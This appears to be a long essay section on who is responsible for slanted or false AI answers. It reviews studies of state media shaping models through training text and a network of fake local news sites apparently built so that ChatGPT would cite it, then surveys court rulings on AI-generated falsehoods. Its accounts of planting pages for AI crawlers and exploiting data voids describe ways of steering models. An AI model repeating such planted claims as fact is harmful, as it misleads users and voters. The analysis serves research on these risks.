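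None of these studies tested a neutral tone directly. Shi and colleagues' fake counsellor claimed a definite identity, and Hou and colleagues varied how articles described AI, not how an AI system wrote. Researchers could test tone directly by telling participants the shop worker's story and changing only whether the reply began with "Studies show", "I think" or "The employment office's view is". Participants would then divide the blame among the technology company, the office and the worker. If those who read the impersonal "Studies show" version blamed the worker more, or blamed nobody, a neutral tone would be hiding who is responsible as well as the slant.

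## How much responsibility falls on the sources of the training text?

Whether the retailers' trade association shares responsibility for misleading the shop worker depends partly on how much one source can shape a model's answers. The best evidence is about governments, which publish a lot of text, sometimes in wording that researchers can trace.

### From government scripts to chatbot answers

In the *Nature* paper *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six studies to trace the Chinese government's wording from newspapers to chatbots. Chinese newspapers, including commercial ones, print articles that the central government has written and ordered them to run. The researchers collected 530,694 of these scripted articles and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They call all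 of this text "state-coordinated media".

Researchers first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for wording from state-coordinated articles. About 3.1 million of its nearly 190 million Chinese documents (1.64%) shared long runs of wording with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other pages.

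Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so the researchers in the second study tested commercial models for traces of state-coordinated media. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases that were typical of such media. A model that can finish such a phrase was probably trained on text that contains it. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

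The third study tested whether this kind of text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, an older open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, or Chinese web pages that excluded both. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's, where 50% would mean no change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model answered that China is a democratic country.

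The fourth study compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but saw no consistent difference on questions that weren't about China. When a language model did the judging, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

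In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. They asked about 134 questions per country, in that language and in English. The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to its government than the English answer. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable or the national-language one was slightly less so.

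### Which steps show cause and effect

Only some of these steps show that one thing caused another.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| State-coordinated text is in open training collections (study 1) | Direct count | Commercial developers may use a different mix of text |
| Commercial models learned from it (study 2) | Inference from memorised phrases | Memorising a phrase doesn't show that it affected other answers |
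| Training on it makes answers more favourable (study 3) | Causal experiment | The model was small and old, and had only extra training |
| Asking in Chinese makes answers more favourable (studies 4 and 5) | Causal for the language, correlational for state media | Other Chinese text could produce the same gap |
| National-language answers are more favourable where the press is less free (study 6) | Correlation | These countries differ in many other ways |

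The most serious doubt concerns the step from the third study to the fourth. Ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable to the government, though less so than scripted news did, so some of the gap between Chinese and English answers would probably exist without any scripts. But the state influences ordinary Chinese web pages too, because censors remove criticism and people avoid writing it. The scripts had more effect than other state-controlled news about the same events, which is better evidence that the scripts themselves matter.

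Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. That seems right for China, but is less certain for the other countries, where nobody has traced the wording.

Most of the commercial models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies on newer ones. The newer models completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases. Part of this increase is expected because larger models memorise more text of every kind. Every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

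DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages, and used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" in English. Comparing answers between languages understates the slant of a model like this.

### Rare overall, common in some languages

State media are a tiny part of the web text that models learn from. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from two open training collections. They counted as state media both outlets whose content a government controls and publicly funded broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. In the English collection, state media supplied 0.19% of pages in 2025.

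Within that small share, government-controlled outlets' portion of the English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Controlled outlets more than doubled their pages around 2016, but the steep rise in their portion since late 2024 happened because independent publishers told web crawlers to stay away. The independent publishers' pages fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed much less.

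The exact percentages depend on how one classifies outlets. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels newly counted Voice of America and its sister stations as government-controlled. With 2022 labels, the percentage rose from 33% to 82%.

State media matter more in languages with little other text online. They supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, mostly from controlled outlets, compared with 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese ones. Waight and colleagues found a higher Chinese figure, 1.64%, but they counted copied wording wherever it appeared, which was mostly outside state media sites, whereas Li and colleagues counted pages on those sites. A developer who checked only web addresses would miss most of the copies.

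Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, studied which news outlets AI systems link to. In data drawn mainly from English questions, five systems showed no overall preference for state-controlled outlets after accounting for how many visitors those outlets had. A second dataset included many questions in other languages. When people asked in their own country's language and the answer cited that country's outlets, state-controlled outlets got 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same share of visitors.

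State-controlled outlets' share of AI citations was 1.01 times their share of web traffic, almost exactly what their popularity would predict, while the figure for matched commercial outlets was only 0.61. So the AI systems under-cited commercial news more than they over-cited state media. The result rests on 2,961 citations in 16 countries and comes mainly from Russia and China. Carragher warns that firm statistical claims from this dataset are hard to defend, and treats the findings on AI as hypotheses for further research.

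The three sets of results are fairly consistent with each other. An average across the whole web, or across mostly English questions, shows little sign of state media because English has so much other text. Someone who asks in Belarusian or Uyghur gets answers drawn from a much smaller pool of text, and a government may have written a good part of it. The departure of independent publishers could also help explain why AI systems cite commercial outlets less than their popularity would suggest, although nobody has tested this.

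### When the model looks something up

Carragher's figures concern retrieval, while those of Waight and colleagues concern what models learned in training. The difference matters for responsibility because training text may not affect an answer until years later, by which time its author's name has been lost. In retrieval, a page published in September can shape an answer in October, and the system has the address of each of the few pages it uses.

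Li and colleagues tested retrieval by giving four older models state media articles and asking which country owned each of 251 disputed territories. Articles from one country's outlets moved the answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners. The wording in such articles can be calm. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and Ukrainian ones that Russia had "annexed" it. When the researchers pooled articles from every country that claimed a territory, the models' answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the study used as its measure of accuracy.

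Retrieval also gives people a reason to write pages for chatbots. Before the American elections of November 2026, ChatGPT told an NPR reporter that Sean McCann, a Democrat running for Congress in Michigan, had the "most detailed published affordability plan" in the race. It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which describes itself as a local news outlet. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) found that the Beacon had published only 16 articles, all about McCann. It was one of 37 related sites that promoted mostly Democratic candidates. Huo couldn't discover who ran the sites, and one of the candidates they promoted said she didn't know either.

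Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that someone set up all the sites on 15 September and registered all but one within eight minutes. The sites were open to AI crawlers, and many of their articles took the form of questions and answers. Each site also had a plain-text list of its articles in a format meant for language models, which few websites provide. When NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT in late October, 19 of the answers cited the network. Gemini and Google's AI summaries never cited it, though Gemini declined to answer seven times.

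NPR asked each question only once and was looking for this network, so the figures don't show how often ordinary voters came across it. They do show how quickly a planted page can appear in an answer. They also show that a link doesn't necessarily reveal a source's standpoint, since a voter who checked the citation would have found what looked like a local newspaper.

Planted pages are most likely to influence AI answers on subjects nobody else has written about, which researchers call data voids. The Global Disinformation Index, which rates websites for their risk of spreading disinformation, tested this in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by asking models about claims that appeared on pro-Kremlin sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which the brief says it had not. Mistral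 Large, a French model, once answered, "Yes, as of August 2026". Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it couldn't find independent confirmation.

Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers, but they didn't always endorse it. Claude presented it as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers on such claims. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. Those are high rates for false or contested claims, but the test covered only two models, with 128 answers from each, and the questions targeted gaps in coverage. GDI, which commissioned the analysis, also has an interest in the result, because it has supplied advertisers with lists of sites to avoid and the brief recommends similar lists for AI.

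Other tests are more reassuring. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well, although some AI summaries in search engines warranted more caution.

Researchers also disagree about whether Russia is deliberately "grooming" models by flooding the web with text. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a small peer-reviewed study from 2025, found little evidence of this and blamed gaps in coverage for most references to Kremlin-linked sites. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* replies that documents leaked after that study show Russia explicitly targeting AI systems. Both could be right, because a government can try to influence models but have little success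 except on topics that almost no one else covers.

### An author, a lobby group and a planted page

Suppose a shopkeeper wrote on a forum in 2015 that a higher minimum wage had forced them to lay off a shop assistant. The post was honest, and the technology company later trained its model on it. The post contributed only minutely to the chatbot's reply about job losses, and the shopkeeper gains nothing from the chatbot. They couldn't have foreseen this use and had no practical way to prevent it. Judged on the same grounds as the company and the employment office, the shopkeeper bears essentially no responsibility for misleading the worker. They owed the forum's readers an honest account, but never agreed to give balanced information to the office's visitors.

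Authors today can foresee this use and refuse it, but their refusals don't always work. *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, found that several chatbots seemed to ignore publishers' instructions to crawlers. When refusals do work, they can make the remaining text worse, as the figures on independent publishers suggest. It would be strange to blame those publishers for leaving, because they have no duty to give a company their work for free, and the company could offer to pay for it. Payment may not solve every problem, since the test also found that licensing deals didn't guarantee accurate citations.

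The trade association is in a different position because it meant to persuade people, but it did so openly. Anyone who read its reports could see that retailers had written them and could allow for that. If the reports described the research fairly from the employers' side, the association didn't mislead its readers, and the worker was misled only because the reply left out the association's name. Advocacy is also useful, because a model that had never learned the employers' case would give workers a poorer answer.

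The association would bear more responsibility if its reports misrepresented the evidence, for example by claiming that no study had ever found a different result, because that claim would be false no matter who repeated it. Its responsibility would also grow a little because, by 2026, a lobby group knows that models will absorb what it publishes. It could reasonably be expected to write "retailers argue" in the text itself and not rely on a logo at the top of the page. But this is a modest duty, and the association can't make a model keep those words.

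A model can also add false claims that its sources never made. A Munich court found that the pages an AI answer linked to didn't contain its false claim, so it would be unfair to blame the people who wrote them.

The people behind the Kalamazoo Beacon have much less excuse. They hid who they were and seem to have built the sites for chatbots to find. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns will naturally try to get their message into AI answers, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. That distinction seems right. A union that published questions and answers about the minimum wage under its own name would do nothing wrong by inviting every AI crawler to read them.

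The deception works even if the content is true. McCann may really have had the most detailed plan, but a voter would still want to know that the outlet praising it had never written about anyone else.

Chinese state media don't fit neatly into any of these groups. When a state news agency publishes under its own name, it resembles the trade association. When the government places its scripts in commercial newspapers, it hides the source from human readers, whether or not it has thought about AI. Waight and colleagues believe that the effect on models has so far been unintentional. That lessens the government's blame for the chatbots' answers, but the harm is a predictable result of a deception it did intend. Unlike a lobby group, a government that censors can also remove opposing views from the web as well as add its own. It therefore bears more responsibility for a one-sided supply of text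 than an open advocate does.

### What developers select and remove

Developers are no less responsible when a source is also at fault. They decide which text to collect and how much weight to give it, and they train models in a way that, Waight and colleagues write, "severs information and opinion from their source". On this view, the developer made the association's argument look like a finding.

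The laundering metaphor in Hendrix (2026), *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, also appears in the *Nature* article. It describes the result well, since text with a known and suspect origin comes out looking clean. It describes the developer's conduct less well, because money launderers know they are hiding where the money came from, while a developer may not know that a particular forum page repeats a government script.

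Developers can reply that nobody can vet the web. Someone who spent one minute on each Chinese document in CulturaX would need about 360 years without a break, and software that blocked known government and news sites would miss 88% of the matching documents. This is a good answer to anyone who expects developers to check every page. It would be unfair to blame the technology company merely because its training text included the association's reports.

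But a developer doesn't have to read every page to find a slant. University researchers measured how much state-coordinated text an open collection contained, and compared a model's answers in different languages. A developer can run the same tests on its own text and models, and can fix more of what it finds than the researchers can. The reply is therefore a good excuse for not knowing about a particular document, but not for failing to test for a well-known kind of slant.

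The reply is much weaker for retrieval, where a system only has to assess a few pages. The Beacon was about five weeks old when NPR ran its test, and all its articles were about one candidate. Google's systems didn't cite the network, and the company said it had detected a policy violation and acted on it. Keeping such sites out was therefore feasible. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources "so people can explore and make their own judgements", but people can't judge a source properly when it lies about what it is. NPR then asked one question five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time. Once NPR reported the sites, OpenAI could no longer say it didn't know about them, and its share of the responsibility grew.

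The developer bears most of the responsibility for slant that a model learned from openly published text, and the authors bear very little. Whoever plants a deceptive page is fully responsible for the deception, and a developer that could have caught the page with reasonable effort is responsible for passing it on.

### What filtering costs

Tilde, a Latvian company, has shown how a developer can control what its model learns from a government. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built an open model for 34 European languages. The model's training text came partly from CulturaX and from the multilingual collection that Li and colleagues searched, so state media in such collections is a practical problem for developers.

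The team first blocked websites on lists of known propaganda outlets, many of which are banned in the European Union. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material. The team then sorted the Russian text into 200 topics, using a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They deleted every topic whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

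The second step could catch propaganda that had spread to ordinary sites, which a list of addresses can't do. But it removed documents by subject, whether or not they were reliable. It could remove a Russian journalist's report on war crimes along with the defence ministry's denial of them, and it could also remove a gay Russian's account of their own life. The older filters for C4 also removed writing about LGBT people, though by accident. A model trained this way has to learn about Russian history mostly from text in other languages, which has slants of its own.

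Filtering also makes the developer more responsible for the result. A company that removes material for its "anti-Western" sentiment has made a political judgment, and users who disagree can fairly ask for its reasons. It also loses the excuse, however weak, that its model just reflects the web. Bergmanis and colleagues at least describe what they removed and why, so outsiders can criticise the choice. Testing whether the filtering made answers about Ukraine more accurate would require training the same model with and without the deleted topics.

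A similar filter would have served the shop worker poorly. If the technology company had deleted all text about wages and lobbying, it would have lost the unions' replies and much of the public argument over Card and Krueger's study along with the association's reports. The model might then have been less slanted on the minimum wage because it had less information about it.

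## Whom do courts and laws hold liable?

If the shop worker sued over the reply about job losses, they would have to show that somebody broke a legal duty and, in most kinds of case, that a loss followed. The judge wouldn't ask who deserved the most blame. Judges in several countries have ruled on AI answers, mostly in cases involving false statements about a particular person, company or purchase. These cases are not much like the worker's complaint, but they show whom a court treats as the speaker when software writes the sentence.

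### The Munich injunction against Google

In January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Above the links, Google showed an AI-generated summary, which it calls an AI Overview. The summary began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into unknowingly taking out subscriptions, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later produced similar allegations in different words.

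The publishing house and a subsidiary sued. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, found that none of the linked pages connected them with the suspect companies named in the summaries. The first page listed was a law firm's warning about a different business and didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers had written to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had brought up much the same allegations. On 28 May the court issued a preliminary injunction that bans Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

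German courts normally require a search engine to act only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation on a page it links to. They reason that no company can check the whole web, and that people couldn't use the web without search engines. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews because the summaries answered the question in their own words, arranged the material under their own headings and, above all, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court added that Google alone controls the algorithms and could have compared the summaries with their sources without contacting the authors, and that people can use the web without AI summaries. It therefore treated the summaries as Google's own statements. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes this theory of liability as unusual, although the falsehood itself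 was ordinary.

The court attributed the statements to Google, which offers the software, and held Google liable as a speaker. It therefore didn't need to decide whether software can assert anything. But it gave the statements less free-speech protection than a person's opinion would get, because an algorithm produced them and they expressed nobody's conviction. The court explained that offering AI search is mainly a business activity and only secondarily a contribution to public debate.

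Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if readers could have disproved it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, because many people read only the front page. The AI Overviews made sense on their own and gave no hint that they might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check them. The court also said the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every answer. The summaries contained no warning, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a prominent one would have helped Google.

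The publishers didn't have to prove that Google was at fault, because German law doesn't require fault for this kind of injunction. The court ordered Google not to repeat the claims and awarded no damages. Google had already changed the summaries, but the court saw nothing to stop the algorithm from producing the same claims again.

According to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), Google said in June that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal. No appeal ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

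### The same feature in Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, another German court took a different view of Google's AI Overviews. A perfume company had complained that the overviews named its brands while recommending cheaper imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) dismissed the case. Under EU trademark law, Google would have been liable only if it had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The court held that a reasonably attentive user sees an AI Overview as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own.

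*When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison by the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the Berlin and Munich rulings don't necessarily conflict. The summaries in the Berlin case largely repeated what the linked pages contained, while those in the Munich case added accusations and advice. On this reading, a company is more likely to be liable the further an answer departs from its sources.

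That explains the different results, but the courts' reasons are still hard to reconcile. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google can influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found it not responsible because the content depended on what others had published and Google didn't steer it. The courts also made different assumptions about what an ordinary user believes, which researchers could test with a survey.

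A one-sided answer about the minimum wage looks more like the Berlin case. If an AI Overview accurately summarised the trade association's reports and linked to them, it would add nothing to its sources, and a court might well treat it as a search result. An earlier German case supports this view. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

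### Defamation in the United States

American plaintiffs have mostly sued for defamation, harming someone's reputation with a false statement. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) lists five things a plaintiff must show under Delaware law: the statement is defamatory, it reached a third party, it refers to the plaintiff, the third party understood it as defamatory, and it caused injury. Other states have similar requirements.

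The plaintiff must usually also prove something about the speaker's state of mind. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, a public figure has had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Private individuals generally need only prove negligence, a lack of reasonable care.

These rules suit newspapers, where lawyers can question the reporter who wrote a sentence and the editor who read it. At an AI company, nobody writes or reads a false sentence before it reaches the user. The company knows that its model sometimes invents things, but that doesn't mean it knows a particular statement about a particular person is false. A plaintiff's best evidence is often a complaint that the company received and ignored.

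Three cases show how much depends on the facts.

**Walters v. OpenAI** began in 2023, when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group, although Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon found that the claim was false and never published it. Walters had suffered no actual loss. The judge also found no negligence or malice, reasoning that if releasing a model that makes mistakes were enough for negligence, a developer would be liable no matter how careful it was.

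**Wolf River Electric v. Google.** Late in 2024, Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that it had asked too late and sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026).

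If Wolf River can prove its account, its case is much stronger than Walters's. It has customers who believed the false claim and acted on it, and a court may require it to prove only negligence, because a solar company isn't obviously a public figure.

**Starbuck v. Google.** Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google doesn't contend that any of them are true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck hadn't shown a loss, identified who received the statements or alleged facts that would prove malice. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams rejected the request in full.

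The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide who is right. At this stage a Delaware court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Google also accepted, for the purposes of its request, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't have to decide that either.

Starbuck's complaints to Google are probably his best evidence of malice. He raised the problem publicly in 2023 and 2024 and wrote to its legal department twice in the summer of 2025. All 22 statements date from after those letters. But the judge hadn't seen the letters and didn't know which false claims they identified. A company told about one invented accusation doesn't necessarily know that the next one is false, though it may be reckless to leave the tool running unchanged.

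Some of the other evidence is weaker. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that this statement can't be reliable if, as Starbuck argues, the AI constantly makes things up. Google's objection seems fair, and its own records would be much better evidence.

ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes a Google spokesperson who also pointed to the user's role, saying that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading. This would be a reasonable defence against someone who set out to provoke a false answer, but not against Wolf River's customers, who by their account were just looking up a company. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar claims, but the two sides settled, so the case produced no ruling for other companies and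 courts to follow.

### Does Section 230 protect AI answers?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may let an American company avoid these questions. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped create or develop.

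How far Section 230 covers AI answers is unsettled. An AI company can argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, and older cases about search engines give that argument some support. In 2016 a federal appeals court considered a Google search result that had run two neighbouring court cases together, so that a man's name appeared beside a reference to child indecency. The court held that Section 230 protected Google because Google had only shortened and displayed someone else's text automatically.

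The opposing argument is that a language model writes new sentences. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so falls outside the protection. His remark was not a ruling. *Bouck*, a later case that bears on AI-generated advertising, gives the argument some support. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The bulletin stresses that the ruling came early in the case and doesn't bind other courts.

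Whether Section 230 protects an AI company may depend on how closely the chatbot's wording follows a source. If a chatbot quotes a web page accurately and links to it, the claim still comes from the page's author. An accusation that appears in no source can hardly be information from somebody else. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as a summary that repeats a source's claim but drops the words "opponents allege". The ruling in Starbuck's case against Google leaves the question open because none of Google's three arguments relied on Section 230.

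### What happens to the original authors

The Munich court concluded that the publishers couldn't have sued the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never made the false claims. This was one of its reasons for holding Google liable. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, a victim of a less obvious one would have nobody to sue.

An author who lies about a company online can be liable even if most people read the lie in an AI answer, because Section 230 protects the service that carries a statement but not the person who wrote it. The company would have to find the author, though, which may be simple when the answer links to the page but is usually impossible when the model learned the claim in training.

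Authors who are merely wrong about the world face little legal risk. Two people who used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat became so ill that they needed liver transplants. In 1991 an American appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable, because product liability law covers physical products and not the ideas in a book, and because a publisher has no general duty to check an author's facts. The court worried that such a duty would discourage people from publishing.

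The retailers' trade association is even safer from liability. It used its reports to argue for a position in a public debate, which American law strongly protects, and the reports injured nobody. The association is therefore not liable for how the chatbot used them, and neither is the shopkeeper who posted on a forum.

### The airline and its chatbot

The defendants so far developed their models and ran the services themselves. The employment office only deploys someone else's model, and the best-known ruling on an organisation in that position comes from Canada.

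In 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the same website explaining that the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and Air Canada refused the refund.

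In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it couldn't be liable for the chatbot's information, along with its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot's link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

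The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its logic would apply to the employment office. A user deals with the organisation whose name is on the website and usually doesn't know who built the model. If the office had to pay compensation, it could try to recover the money from the technology company under their contract. Whether it succeeded would depend on what the company had promised, and many suppliers' contracts limit their liability.

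The legal basis in Moffatt's case was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a statement that is untrue, inaccurate or misleading, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance on the statement, and a resulting loss. A true statement can qualify if it is misleading. The reply to the worker would arguably meet that requirement, but the loss would be much harder to prove. Moffatt could point to the price of a ticket, whereas a worker who came away with a false belief about economics has lost no money. Even a worker who turned down a shop job because of the reply would have to prove that they would otherwise have taken it, and that it was reasonable to rely on three sentences.

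### True statements that mislead

Courts have long known that true sentences can leave a false impression, and they sometimes provide a remedy. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Tennessee considered a newspaper report about a woman who had shot a Mrs Nichols. According to the report, the woman had arrived at the Nichols home and found her own husband there with Mrs Nichols. This was true, but the newspaper left out that Mr Nichols and two neighbours were also in the room. The court held that literal truth was no defence if the article as a whole conveyed a false meaning, in this case that Mrs Nichols was having an affair.

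The reply to the worker misleads in the same way, by leaving out the fact that would change the reader's conclusion. But Mrs Nichols had a reputation to defend, and the reply damages nobody's. It misrepresents economists as a group, but a group that large can't normally sue for defamation. Card and Krueger couldn't sue either, because leaving out their work doesn't attack their character.

Even an identifiable victim will often lose in court. The Munich publishers also objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, but the court found that neither summary contained this claim and that readers could at most have inferred it. German law forbids an implied claim only if it is factual and readers are practically forced to infer it. Otherwise, the court explained, speakers would have to predict and rule out every conclusion a reader might draw, which would restrict free speech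 too much.

Courts have good reason to be cautious about holding people liable for what they leave out. Any short answer omits something, and a court that could punish incomplete accounts of the minimum wage would have great power over political debate. This reason is somewhat weaker for a company whose model answers millions of people, particularly since the Munich court gave AI output less protection than a person's opinion. But judges would still have to decide what a fair summary of each dispute contains, and they have no special skill at that.

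The law is strongest against false statements that harm an identifiable person and weakest against slanted accounts that mislead many people slightly. Wachter and colleagues propose a duty of truthfulness that would cover some of these slanted accounts, but it is not yet law.

### Answers sold as unbiased

Consumer law looks more promising because it often requires neither a false statement nor an intent to deceive. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. Even a half-truth can be deceptive under this standard. The standard is close to the ordinary meaning of "misleading", so it is worth testing against three versions of the worker's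 case.

In the first version, the technology company advertises its chatbot as giving "unbiased answers on every topic". This is the strongest case for the FTC, which requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. In December 2024, the agency announced a settlement applying this rule to IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for this claim, and did not have to prove that the company meant to deceive its customers.

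Political bias is harder to prove than bias in facial recognition. A tester can count how often software misidentifies women and men, but there is no agreed way to count how often AI answers are unfair to employers. The technology company could cite a favourable result from its own test as a reasonable basis for its claim. It could also argue that "unbiased" is vague praise that no reasonable buyer takes literally. The FTC's case would be stronger if the company had claimed something exact, such as equal treatment of left and right on a named test, or if it had found a slant in its own tests and kept quiet about it.

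In the second version, the company makes no claims and the employment office promises "impartial information" on its website. Consumer law mainly governs businesses selling things, and a city office that gives free advice may fall outside it. The worker would have to rely on whatever rules bind public bodies. The federal purchasing rules on unbiased AI wouldn't help, because agencies enforce them through their contracts with suppliers.

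In the third version, the answers sound neutral, but nobody claims that they are. The FTC looks at the overall impression a product gives and can find an implied claim without an express one. A claim can be deceptive even if it would mislead only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. In Verasight's poll, 35% of Americans called generative AI a neutral tool, but the poll asked about AI in general, not about what a particular chatbot's tone led people to believe. The FTC would need a survey in which people read the chatbot's answers and reported what they thought the answers implied. Without that evidence, a court seems unlikely to treat a neutral tone as an advertising claim.

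European law has a similar rule. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers factually correct information if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer into a purchasing decision. The Berlin ruling suggests a limit to this approach, although the perfume company sued under German unfair-competition law, not as a consumer. It argued that Google's summaries unfairly presented the imitations as equivalent to its own perfumes. The court rejected this claim because the company and Google weren't competitors, even indirectly. Google would have been an indirect competitor only if it had promoted the imitations with the aim of increasing sales. It wasn't paid for naming the imitations and had no part in selling them, so any increase in their sales was only a side effect, and an answer about the minimum wage has even less connection to a sale.

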